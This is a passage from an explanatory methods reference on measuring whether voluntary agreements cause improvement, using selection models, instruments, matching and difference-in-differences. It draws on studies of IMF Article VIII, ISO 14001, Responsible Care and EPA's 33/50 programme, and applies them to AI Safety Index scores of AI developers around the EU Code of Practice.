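The first step estimates each company's probability of signing. The second step adds a correction term to the score equation. For signatories, the term is:

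**λ = φ(wγ) / Φ(wγ)**

Φ(*wγ*) is the predicted probability of signing, and φ(*wγ*) is the height of the bell curve at the same point. The term is about 0.2 for a signatory with a 90% predicted chance of signing and about 1.8 for one with a 10% chance. The second company probably had a strong reason to sign that the data don't include. If such unexpected signatories also score unexpectedly well, the model attributes that part of their lead to selection. Non-signatories get a negative term, which is furthest from zero for the companies that seemed most likely to sign.

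This correction assumes that *u* and *ε* jointly follow a bell curve, which is hard to verify because nobody observes either. The model is more reliable if *w* includes something that affects signing but does not directly affect safety. Without such a variable, the correction depends entirely on that assumption.

### Using an instrument

Researchers can also use a variable of that kind, called an instrument, without a selection model. Suppose a government holds a lottery among 200 companies and invites 100 of them to sign an agreement. Sixty of the invited companies sign, as do 20 of the others. The invited group later averages 54 on safety and the other group averages 50. The invitations raised the share of signatories by 40 percentage points and the average score by 4 points, so signing must have raised the scores of companies that signed because they were invited by an average of 4 ÷ 0.4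 = 10 points.

The calculation assumes that an invitation affects safety only by leading companies to sign, and that it doesn't put any company off signing. The result applies only to companies that sign because they were invited. It doesn't cover the 20% that would sign uninvited, which may be the most committed to safety, or the 40% that refuse even when invited, which may be the most careless.

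### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Political scientists applied several of these methods to the same treaty obligation and disagreed about the result. Countries that accept Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) promise not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent, and the IMF doesn't directly reward it.

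In a simple comparison, the promise appears to have a large effect. Among 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, countries that had accepted the article had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for the others. The percentages are this reference's own calculations from published counts.

*International Law and State Behavior* (Simmons, 2000) used a regression to control for economic conditions, such as growth and volatile trade prices, and for how long a country had gone without restrictions. The predicted probability of restrictions was 87% for a country that had not accepted the article and 69% for an otherwise identical one that had. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country's last restriction and had almost disappeared after six. Simmons argued that countries kept the promise in order to protect their reputations, and knew that acceptance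 wasn't random but didn't correct for this, partly because there was no obvious instrument.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the IMF generally waited until countries had removed most of their restrictions before urging them to accept the article. Among countries that eventually accepted, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over about the four years before acceptance. Other things equal, countries in those four years were already behaving like countries that had accepted.

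Von Stein then built a selection model with separate equations for the two groups' restrictions. Unmeasured influences that made a country more likely to accept the article also made it less likely to impose restrictions (correlation −0.53). After correcting for this, von Stein estimated that acceptance lowered the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year of free payments and by almost nothing after that. On this view, the countries that accepted the article were mostly ones that would have kept their payments free anyway.

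Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a government may accept an obligation because it expects to comply, and still be held back by it when circumstances change. They also argued that lifting restrictions in preparation for acceptance could count as an effect of the treaty, although von Stein had given reasons to doubt that countries lifted them for that purpose.

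Their technical objection was more damaging. Von Stein's joining equation included a variable marking the years after acceptance. Only countries that had accepted had such years, so the variable predicted acceptance perfectly. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of acceptance above 99.9999%. When a variable predicts the outcome perfectly, the standard estimates don't exist, although some software prints numbers anyway.

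Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without the selection correction. The estimated effect for countries that had just lifted restrictions was 13.7 points without the correction and 9.8 with it. Most of the difference from Simmons's original figures came from other choices, especially how to allow for the time since a country's last restriction. The correction doesn't explain why the effect faded either, because by two years after the last restriction the estimate had fallen to about 2 points without the correction and 1 point with it.

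They preferred matching, and compared 66 countries, each observed from four years before acceptance to one year after, with 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not accepted. The average propensity score, or estimated probability of acceptance, was 43% for the countries that accepted and 2% for the comparison periods, so most of the potential comparisons were useless. They found close matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 countries, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. To capture a government's political will to open its economy, they included signs such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system.

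In the matched data, acceptance lowered the probability of restrictions in the following year by 24.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1). That is close to Simmons's peak figure, but the interval also includes von Stein's 13 points. The two estimates measure time differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the matched data can't rule out a modest effect. Matching also dropped about a third of the countries, and the result still depends on the measured signs of political will being good enough.

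Simmons and Hopkins made a good case against von Stein's estimates, but they didn't show that selection was unimportant. Using nearly the same data, the researchers in this exchange got estimates ranging from almost nothing to 27 points. Even the largest is only about half of the 50-point gap in the simple comparison.

### ISO 14001

Selection in the IMF case made the treaty look more effective than it was. Selection may have had the opposite effect for ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its environmental impact. Certified facilities must set up a management system, and most hire an outside auditor to check it. The initial cost ranges from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility.

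*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American facilities that had to follow air pollution rules, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by December 2001. The outcome was the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed a facility as breaking the rules. The study controlled for each facility's compliance record in 1995 and 1996, before the standard existed, and for its size, industry and past inspections.

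Facilities with middling records were the most likely to join. Those that had broken the rules about half the time had a 1.8% predicted chance of joining, compared with about 1% for those that had always complied or never complied. Potoski and Prakash suggested that middling facilities had the most to gain from the standard's reputation. The simple model of joining, in which the best companies always sign, does not predict this because every company in it gets the same benefit.

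Using a two-step model, they estimated that certification reduced the time a facility spent breaking the rules by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year. The 95% confidence interval, calculated for this reference, runs from about 1 to 14 points. They reported that certified facilities broke the rules 11.4% of the time on average and others 12.5%, a difference of only 1.1 points. Taken at face value, these figures imply that certified facilities would have broken the rules about 19% of the time without the standard, so a simple comparison would miss most of its benefit. But the two averages can't both be right, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for all facilities.

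Potoski and Prakash used each facility's toxic emissions as the instrument. They argued that emissions affected the decision to join but had no separate effect on compliance, because air pollution rules mostly specify equipment and record-keeping rather than how much a facility may emit. This is debatable, since a plant that handles more pollution has more equipment that can fail. They reported that the results didn't depend on the instrument, but without it the model has to rely on the assumption that unmeasured factors follow a bell curve. The timing is also imprecise, because a facility certified late in 2001 counted as certified for the whole two years, including the months before it joined.

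When Potoski and Prakash looked only at facilities with perfect past records, the estimated benefit fell to 6.5 points. They concluded that the standard helped weaker facilities more. The difference is too small to be convincing, but it is relevant to whether an agreement should admit only companies that already perform well.

### Responsible Care with instruments

King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care, which had no outside audits in its early years, sped up its members' progress, but their best check for self-selection relied on few companies. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied the same question using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies, and used instrumental variables to deal with self-selection.

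A company decides whether to join for all its plants at once, but each plant has its own pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore use the characteristics of a company's other plants as instruments for membership. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the company, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly change pollution in Louisiana.

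Single-plant companies have no other plants from which to draw instruments, so a second set of instruments covered the full sample. One was whether the company had belonged to the industry's trade association before the association created Responsible Care. Such companies had joined the association for other reasons, and taking part in the programme later became a condition of membership.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that plants in the programme had 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than they would have had outside it. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of decline. They didn't show how the programme could have raised pollution, but they suggest in the working paper that companies may have used membership as a substitute for cutting pollution.

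Both sets of instruments have weaknesses. The first fails if a company that learns to cut pollution in New Jersey applies the lesson in Louisiana. The second fails if the companies that joined the association decades earlier were dirtier for lasting reasons that the controls miss. The researchers tested whether their instruments gave compatible answers, but instruments that are all wrong in the same direction can pass this test. They acknowledged in the working paper that no test can prove an instrument valid.

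The working paper, which used a smaller sample, also found no statistically clear average effect on pollution per worker, but the published study found a 15.1% increase. The published figure is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to reduce pollution than that it raised pollution by a particular amount. It applies mainly to companies whose membership depended on the instruments, such as those already in the association. Companies drawn in by the programme itself may have behaved differently.

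ISO 14001 and Responsible Care both relied on management practices, yet the studies suggest that only ISO 14001 improved its members' performance. Both pairs of researchers point to outside audits, which are a plausible reason for the difference. But one study measured rule-breaking and the other pollution, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of audits. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some researchers find voluntary pollution programmes in general quite effective, while others find them useless or worse.

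### Too few AI developers

These methods need far more companies than the AI evidence covers. The AI Safety Index scores only nine. A regression that included whether a company signed the EU Code, its home region, size, model capability and openness would have to estimate seven numbers from nine scores, so almost any result would fit the data.

The small number of companies limits matching even more. None of the three Chinese developers signed the Code, so there are no Chinese signatories to compare them with, and Mistral is the only European company in the Index. Only the five American companies can be compared with each other. By this reference's calculation, the three that signed the whole Code average 2.32 and the other two average 0.99, a gap of 1.33. If xAI counts as a signatory because it accepted the safety chapter, the gap falls to 0.58, a change larger than most plausible effects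 of the Code.

Google and Meta are the closest match. Both are very large American companies that earn most of their money from advertising, and both signed the White House and Seoul commitments. Google signed the Code and Meta refused, and Google DeepMind scored 0.69 points higher than Meta on the Index. But Google also scored higher than Meta on the White House commitments, based on evidence from before the Code existed, so whatever put Google ahead then probably explains some of the later gap.

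Simmons and Hopkins recommend studying matched pairs like this one closely, because people who know the cases may spot differences that are missing from the data. For example, a dataset of company sizes and home countries would not show that Google bought DeepMind, a laboratory whose founders had long worried about the risks of advanced AI.

A selection model would not work with this sample. Being Chinese perfectly predicts not signing the Code, which would cause the same fault that Simmons and Hopkins found in von Stein's model. The White House scores cover only signatories, so they can't be used to model the decision to join. Adding the Code's smaller signatories wouldn't help much, since its safety chapter doesn't apply to most of them.

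### Invitations, home countries and the European market

A good instrument would get around the problem of unmeasured commitment to safety, if one existed. Invitations to join are a flawed instrument, even though governments rather than firms chose who received them. The White House approached leading companies in 2023, and these companies could also afford more safety work, so invitations would be correlated with safety scores even if signing had no effect. Meetings with officials might also change a company's practices whether or not it signs. A government could create a valid instrument by approaching similar companies in random order, but with only a dozen or so developers, the estimate would still be very imprecise.

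Home country predicts who signed the Code, but it is a poor instrument for estimating the effect of signing. The six companies from outside China average 1.54 on the Index and the three Chinese companies average 0.74, a difference of 0.80. Four of the six signed the whole Code and none of the Chinese companies did. Dividing 0.80 by this two-thirds difference in signing rates gives an apparent effect of 1.20 points. But four of the same six companies also made the White House commitments, and again no Chinese companies did, so the same calculation gives an effect of 1.20 points for those commitments too. The two agreements can't each account for the whole difference, which also reflects national laws, access to computing power, and how much companies publish, none of which depends on signing.

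Dependence on the EU market is a better idea, because a company with more European customers has more reason to sign the Code. But it also has more reason to obey the AI Act, which applies to it whether it signs or not. European sales could therefore improve safety even if the Code had no effect. They also don't predict signing reliably, since Meta refused despite its large European audience. And even a valid estimate would apply only to companies that signed to protect their European business, which may not include those that would have signed anyway.

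*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used regulatory pressure over pollution as an instrument for chemical companies joining Responsible Care. Such pressure could push a company to join without directly affecting accidents at its plants. The AI equivalent might be a company's exposure to copyright disputes, which could discourage it from signing the Code for reasons unrelated to safety. However, xAI signed the safety chapter but not the copyright one, so copyright worries needn't stop a company from making safety commitments. The biggest developers are also likely to face the most copyright claims, so size would again be a confounder.

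### Larger samples of companies

Researchers can get larger samples by studying companies that use AI as well as those that build it. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) covers almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors, which is enough to match companies on size, industry and region. But most large-sample studies of AI governance examine whether it helps the business, not whether it makes AI safer.

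Chen (2026), in *AI Safety Governance and Corporate Innovation Speed*, uses 1,903 yearly observations of Chinese listed companies from 2019 to 2024 to study how voluntary safety governance relates to the speed of innovation. The published description of the data includes detailed rules for selecting companies but no method for handling self-selection. Some of these rules introduce further selection by removing companies that had fewer than two surges in research spending. The remaining companies repeatedly invest heavily in research, and they may adopt safety governance for different reasons from the companies that were removed.

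*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation* (Xiong et al., 2025) examined 2,670 yearly observations of large American companies. Companies whose managers paid more attention to responsible AI on earnings calls produced more patents, and more influential ones. But patents don't measure safety, and talking about responsible AI on an earnings call is a much weaker commitment than signing an agreement.

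*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, comes closer to the right outcome. It relates responsible AI practices, including security and safety measures, to workplace conditions. The regression controls for company size and industry, but not for how committed a company was to begin with. Each manager also reported both the conditions and the practices, so managers who think well of their employer may exaggerate both and create a link between them.

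Annual reports offer even larger samples but contain little information about what companies do. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) analysed 9,821 of them. In 2025, 41% of reports mentioned AI risks, but only 4.3% gave substantive details, such as specific controls or targets. Only seven reports in the whole sample disclosed any harm. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, also relies on what companies acknowledge publicly, because outsiders can't see their internal practices. Matching thousands of companies on this evidence would mostly improve comparisons of what they disclose.

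## Comparing firms before and after they sign

Researchers can compare each signatory with its own earlier record instead of with similar companies. A signatory's home country and its founders' views usually stay the same after it signs, so they can't explain a change. But a simple before-and-after comparison fails if all companies are improving for other reasons. Difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories.

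### Subtracting one change from another

In an earlier example, signatories scored 70 and other companies 45. Suppose that a year before, when nobody had signed, they scored 60 and 40. Signatories gained 10 points and the others 5. If the agreement did not cause the 5 points that both groups gained, its effect is the signatories' other 5 points.

Write *A*₀ and *A*₁ for the signatories' average before and after signing, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ for the other companies' averages at the same times:

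**Estimated effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)**

Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one gives the same answer, 25 − 20 = 5. The gap before the agreement is the estimate of selection bias.

The method estimates *C*, the score signatories would have got without the agreement, by adding the other companies' gain to the signatories' baseline: 60 + 5 = 65. This is right only if the signatories would otherwise have gained exactly as much as the others, an assumption called parallel trends. Bringing *C* into the formula shows what happens if they wouldn't have:

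**Estimated effect = (A₁ − C) + [(C − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)]**

The first term is the true effect on signatories. The term in square brackets is the difference between the two groups' changes that would have appeared even if no firm had signed. The groups can start at very different levels without causing an error, as long as they would have changed at the same rate without the agreement.

With many companies and years, researchers usually run a regression:

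**Y = α + τ + δD + ε**

Each company has its own *α* and each year its own *τ*. *D* is 1 for a signatory in the years after it signs and 0 otherwise, *δ* is the estimated effect, and *ε* covers everything else. *α* accounts for a company's commitment to safety even when it is unmeasured, which matching can't do, provided that commitment adds the same amount to the score every year. It doesn't account for faster improvement due to committed leaders.

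Whether trends are parallel also depends on the units. Suppose joiners cut their pollution from 200 tonnes to 100 while other companies cut theirs from 20 to 10. Both groups halved their pollution, so in percentages the programme appears to have had no effect. In tonnes, though, joiners cut 90 more than the others. The choice of units matters a lot when the largest polluters are the most likely to join.

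### Anticipation, scandals and diverging paths

Companies may start to improve before they sign. If the signatories in the example had already risen from 60 to 64 while officials were drafting the agreement, and researchers took 64 as the baseline, the estimate would fall from 5 points to 1. An earlier baseline would fix this, but the estimate would then also include the effects of whatever else happened during the longer period. The same problem arose in the dispute over the IMF's Article VIII, because countries lifted restrictions in the years before they accepted the article.

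A scandal causes the opposite error. Suppose a company that normally scores 60 drops to 50 after a serious accident, signs an agreement to repair its reputation, and is back at 60 a year later. If other companies' scores don't change, the estimated effect of the agreement is 10 points, even if the company would have recovered anyway. Labour economists call this kind of drop before joining Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who noticed that people's earnings tend to fall just before they enter training programmes.

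Signatories may also have been improving faster for years. If they were gaining 4 points a year more than other companies, a one-year comparison would count those 4 points as an effect of the agreement. Researchers can check for this with several measurements from before the agreement. If the gap between the two groups stayed constant for the five years before signing, parallel trends are more believable but not proven. For example, a new chief executive might sign the agreement and hire a safety team in the same month, and researchers couldn't tell from earlier data that the hiring would have happened anyway.

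### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals. According to EPA's *The 33/50 Program*, the goal was a national cut of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, measured from 1988. Companies had to report their emissions whether or not they joined. Researchers have evaluated the programme many times using the same emissions data and have reached conflicting conclusions.

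*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the EPA invited 10,167 companies and 1,294 joined. Joiners had to file a plan for reducing their emissions, but nobody could enforce it. Joiners cut their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3% between 1990 and 1996, compared with 42.9% for the other companies. The simplest difference-in-differences estimate is 16.4 percentage points.

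There are several reasons to doubt that figure. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, point out that the 1988 baseline let companies take credit for cuts they had made before joining. Some may have made those cuts because of bad publicity when the government began publishing emissions data. By their figures, more than a quarter of the total reduction between 1988 and 1995 came before the programme could have had much effect.

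In an early study of the chemical industry, *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Khanna and Damon (1999) modelled each company's decision to participate in order to correct for self-selection. They found that participation led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases from 1991 to 1993. It also lowered companies' current return on investment, which suggests that joining had a cost, but raised their expected long-run profitability.

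Gamper-Rabindran (2006) then accounted for a law that overlapped with the programme. Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out by 1996 under the Montreal Protocol. Bi and Khanna report that these two made up about 14% of the 1988 releases, and that releases of these two fell by 86% during the programme while releases of the other 15 fell by 40%. On those figures, the two chemicals account for roughly a quarter of the total reduction (calculated for this reference). When Gamper-Rabindran looked only at the other 15, the programme seemed to have reduced releases in some industries but not in others.

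The phase-out applied to joiners and non-joiners alike, but it could still distort a comparison between them. A company that released a lot of the two chemicals was going to report a large cut whether or not it joined, so it had an easy reason to join. Joiners could then show larger cuts than other companies even if the programme had no effect.

In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) studied companies in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995 and concluded that emissions fell because of an independent trend, not the programme. According to Bi and Khanna (a different Khanna), the programme's effect disappeared once Vidovic and Khanna allowed for companies' earlier reductions and for changes common to all companies in a given year. The second adjustment is the *τ* in the regression above. Without it, the programme's estimated effect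 can include a nationwide decline that happened at the same time.

### Why the verdict kept changing

The choice of companies matters as much as the adjustments. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) gives the raw reductions from 1991 to 1995 for several groups. The last column was calculated for this reference.

| Group | Cut by participants | Cut by others | Difference |
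|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in the EPA's data | 41.8% | 30.4% | 11.4 points |
| Publicly owned companies in the study | 42.4% | 43.6% | −1.2 points |
| All facilities of participating companies | 52.3% | 39.5% | 12.8 points |
| Facilities of the publicly owned participants | 46.3% | 42.8% | 3.5 points |

Participants look much better in the full data than in the sample of publicly traded companies. Researchers often use publicly traded companies because they publish the financial details needed to model the decision to join. But investors and the press may push these companies to cut pollution whether or not they join, in which case joining would make less difference.

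In the publicly owned sample, participants had also cut their emissions more than other companies between 1988 and 1990. A comparison that starts in 1988 would credit the programme with those extra cuts, while one that starts in 1991 would exclude them. But if participants had already made their cheapest improvements by then, starting in 1991 could understate the programme's effect.

Most early studies also counted a whole company as a participant if it had joined, although many of its plants had made no commitment. Bi and Khanna found that the participating companies in their data owned 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 took part. When they compared individual facilities, emissions fell about 35% faster each year at participating ones than at others. The published version of their study, *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that the effect looked weaker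 in company-level data, as one would expect if most of the facilities counted as participants had not taken part.

Vidovic and Khanna's 2011 study also used facility data but found no statistically clear effect. It compared participating facilities only with other facilities owned by companies that had joined. The two groups are similar in many ways, but a company could keep its promise by cutting pollution at any of its plants, so the programme may have reduced pollution in the comparison group too. Bi and Khanna included facilities whose owners never joined, which the programme is less likely to have affected but which may have differed more from participants to begin with. With only 126 participating facilities, the 2011 study could also have missed a moderate effect.

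Innes and Sam studied 319 manufacturing companies and included data from 1989 and 1990 to capture trends before the programme. Like Vidovic and Khanna in 2007, they allowed for changes that affected all firms in a given year, but still found that joining reduced pollution. They also found that regulators inspected participants less, even though the EPA had said that joining would not affect enforcement.

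The largest estimate comes from Hoang, McGuire and Prakash (2016), in *Is there Life after Death?*, who began with a difference-in-differences comparison of about 20,000 facilities. They estimate that participation reduced toxicity-weighted emissions of the target chemicals by as much as 66% while the programme ran, and by a further 20–30% between its end and 2013. The raw figures suggest a much smaller effect. If participating facilities cut their releases by 52.3% and others by 39.5%, participants' releases ended up only about 21% lower than if they had fallen by the same percentage as the others'. However, the raw figures aren't weighted by toxicity, so the two aren't directly comparable.

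Hoang and colleagues also found that participants reduced their emissions of chemicals the programme didn't cover, by up to 27% while it ran and up to 60% afterwards. They suggest that companies had adopted cleaner methods that affected other chemicals too, which is plausible because participants also took more steps to prevent pollution at its source. But companies that were already becoming cleaner for their own reasons would show the same pattern. A large apparent effect on something an agreement doesn't cover is a reason to suspect that participants and non-participants would have followed different trends anyway.

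The later studies are good evidence that the programme had some effect, at least on facilities that joined at the start. Bi and Khanna found a clear effect for facilities that joined in 1991 and none for those that joined later. The size of the effect is still very uncertain.

### The AI Safety Index before and after the EU Code

The AI Safety Index allows a small version of the same comparison for the EU Code, because its Summer 2025 scores predate signing and the evidence for its Summer 2026 edition runs to ten months after signing. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for the Summer 2025 edition from 24 March to 24 June 2025, and reviewers finished grading on 9 July, the day before the final Code came out. xAI announced its partial signature on 31 July (Outlook Business, 2025). The first list of signatories, published on 1 August, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (MLex,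 *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed*, 2025).

The table also includes the December 2024 and December 2025 editions. The averages, changes and estimates below were calculated for this reference.

| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 | Change, July 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
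| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| **Average of these three** | **1.67** | **2.17** | **2.35** | **2.32** | **+0.15** |
| xAI (safety chapter only) | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| **Average of the others** | **0.84** | **0.82** | **1.10** | **0.83** | **+0.01** |

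Signatories led by 1.49 points in July 2026, but they had already led by 1.35 points a year earlier. About 90% of the later gap existed before anyone signed. The difference-in-differences estimate is the remaining 0.14 points.

Of the seven companies ranked in July 2025, the top three later signed the whole Code, the fourth signed one chapter, and the bottom three signed nothing. This is good evidence that better performers joined, at least among these seven. It doesn't show that they joined because of their safety practices, since the bottom two are Chinese and had less reason to sign a European code.

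### How fragile the estimate is

The +0.14 estimate would have been almost exactly zero if xAI's score had not fallen from 1.23. Meta and Z.ai, which didn't sign, each improved slightly more than any signatory.

xAI accepted the Code's safety chapter, the part most relevant to the Index, so it is odd to count its falling score in the Code's favour. The estimate changes sign if xAI is treated differently or if the comparison stops at December 2025.

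| How xAI is counted | Estimate to December 2025 | Estimate to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-signatory | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| Left out | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| Signatory | −0.27 | −0.24 |

The estimates aren't evidence that the Code did harm, even though five of the six are negative, because the scores vary too much from one edition to the next. DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points between July and December 2025 and then fell by 0.55, although the company didn't sign anything. Of the 35 ways to pick three "signatories" from the seven companies, 16 give an estimate of at least +0.14, so signatories chosen at random would do as well as the real ones nearly half the time.

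The Index also changed, from 33 indicators in July 2025 to 37 in July 2026. Difference-in-differences cancels out a change in scoring only if it affects both groups equally, and some of these changes didn't. For example, signing the EU Code became an indicator after the July 2025 edition. If reviewers gave it the same weight as the nine other indicators in its domain, it would add about 0.07 points to the gap, half of the estimated effect, without any change in safety. All three signatories got a lower grade for information sharing in 2026 than in 2025, so other changes must have outweighed this bonus.

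Companies also changed how much they told the Future of Life Institute. In December 2025 the Institute praised Anthropic and Google DeepMind for becoming more transparent by completing its survey. By the next edition, Meta had also answered the survey and xAI had stopped answering, so Meta's rise and xAI's fall could partly reflect changes in disclosure. Reviewers in December 2025 also praised safety practices that Chinese law requires, which may help explain why both Chinese companies in the table improved so much in that edition. Any such credit would go only to non-signatories, which would make the Code look worse.

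The grading panel also changed, from six reviewers in July 2025 to seven in July 2026, with only four people serving both times. A stricter panel would lower every company's scores, which the method can account for. But a new reviewer who cares more about military contracts, for example, would affect some companies' scores more than others.

A real effect might be concentrated in the areas the Code covers and be hard to see in the overall score. In safety frameworks, which the Code requires, the signatories' average grade rose from 1.77 to 2.33 and the others' from 0.65 to 0.85, giving an estimated effect of about +0.37. But the same calculation gives +0.63 for existential safety, which the Future of Life Institute says leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address. As with the chemicals that the 33/50 programme didn't cover, the larger gain outside the agreement's main subject suggests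 that something other than the agreement was separating the companies. Both estimates are approximate because they come from rounded letter grades.

### Was July 2025 early enough?

Companies had seen most of the Code long before the July 2025 scores. Drafts came out in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that expected to sign could have started preparing months before the Institute collected its evidence.

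The scores in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) provide limited evidence. Among the six companies it graded, the three future signatories already led the other three by 0.83 points in December 2024, when the Code was at an early stage. By July 2025, their lead had grown by 0.37 points.

If the companies were preparing for the Code, that increase is part of its effect, and December 2024 is the right baseline. The estimate for the six companies then rises to +0.54. If the signatories were improving faster anyway, their lead should have kept growing at the same rate, adding about 0.6 points over the following year. It grew by only 0.17 for these six companies, so the estimate would be about −0.4. The increase may also come from the Institute's revision of its indicators between the two editions, in which case neither estimate means much. OpenAI gained 0.78 points in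 those seven months and Z.ai lost 0.49, which seems like a lot for their actual practices to have changed.

Only two editions came out before signing, too few to tell these explanations apart. The AI Act's legal duties also began to apply the day after the first list of signatories appeared, so even a clear change in the gap might not be due to the Code.

Mistral, the lowest-scoring signatory, would be an especially useful case, but the Institute didn't grade it in 2025. If it had scored above 0.74 that year, including it would have turned the +0.14 estimate negative. If it had scored the same as in 2026, the estimate would have been +0.10.

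Reviewers could fix some of these problems by applying the 2026 indicators, except those for signing agreements, to what all the companies, including Mistral, had published by early July 2025. The same panel could grade both years. This would remove the changes in scoring and supply the missing baselines, but the comparison would still rest on a handful of companies, and old survey answers would be hard to recover.

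## Overlapping laws, imitation and rewritten pledges

Regrading the companies' 2025 documents would make their safety scores easier to compare, but it wouldn't remove any effect of the laws that began to apply between the two editions of the AI Safety Index. Some of those laws require the same practices as the voluntary agreements.

### Laws that cover the same practices

| Law | When it applies | Duties that overlap with the agreements |
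|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Assessing and reducing severe risks, securing models, reporting serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting on new models, reporting critical incidents, protecting whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publishing a safety framework, reporting incidents |

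Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. The Future of Life Institute listed it with the California and New York laws as "either already in force or set to take effect" in mid-2026.

Anthropic (2026) said that California, New York and the EU had started to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Publishing a framework is also the clearest promise in the Seoul commitments. A company that improved its framework in early 2026 could have been keeping that promise, or obeying one law and preparing for another. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Meta had refused to sign the EU Code, so the laws are the more likely reason in its case.

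The direction of the bias depends on which companies a law affects most. If a law holds everyone to the same standard, the companies furthest below it have to improve most. When those are mostly non-signatories, the gap between them and signatories narrows, and the agreement looks less effective than it is. But a law that mainly affects signatories makes their agreement look more effective. SB 53 could do this, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

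The Index scores show no sign of this second pattern. Between July 2025 and July 2026, the three companies that signed the whole Code gained 0.15 points on average, while the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai gained 0.18 (calculated for this reference). If American laws had inflated the Code's apparent effect, the signatories should have gained more than the Chinese companies. However, the scores are too noisy to rule out such an effect.

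Signing several agreements causes a similar problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have joined all five of the main agreements, while Alibaba and DeepSeek have joined none. Estimates of any one agreement's effect will tend to be too high because they include the effects of the other four. Researchers could estimate the combined effect of all five instead, but a government couldn't use that to decide which agreement to copy.

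Laws can also change where a company records its safety practices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) leaves legal requirements that go beyond the policy to separate documents, and the company now has a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. A study that scored only the voluntary policy would miss anything recorded only in the framework, while a study that scored both would count practices the law requires as voluntary.

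### Companies that copy without signing

Non-signatories can copy signatories' practices, which makes a successful agreement look weaker than it is. In the earlier example, signatories rose from 60 to 70 and other companies from 40 to 45, and the agreement accounted for 5 points of the signatories' 10-point gain. If the other companies copy some of the signatories' new practices and reach 48 instead, the difference-in-differences estimate falls to 10 − 8 = 2 points. If they reach 50, the estimate is zero, even though the agreement has helped every company.

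The EU suggests that companies that refuse to sign the Code do a gap analysis, which encourages this kind of copying because a careful company could end up following much of the Code.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) resemble other agreements. Seventeen companies signed them in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and apparently DeepSeek, which the English version calls "DeepQuest". Another signatory, Zhipu (now Z.ai), had also signed in Seoul.

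Much of the Chinese text overlaps with the 2023 White House commitments. In both, signatories promise to have experts attack their models before release, to explain what the models can and can't do, and to share safety research. Both texts end with a promise to help with large social problems, which the White House text calls "society's greatest challenges" and the Chinese text calls "the most pressing challenges faced by society". The Chinese text describes such commitments as "key to earning the trust of the global community", which suggests that the signatories had foreign readers in mind.

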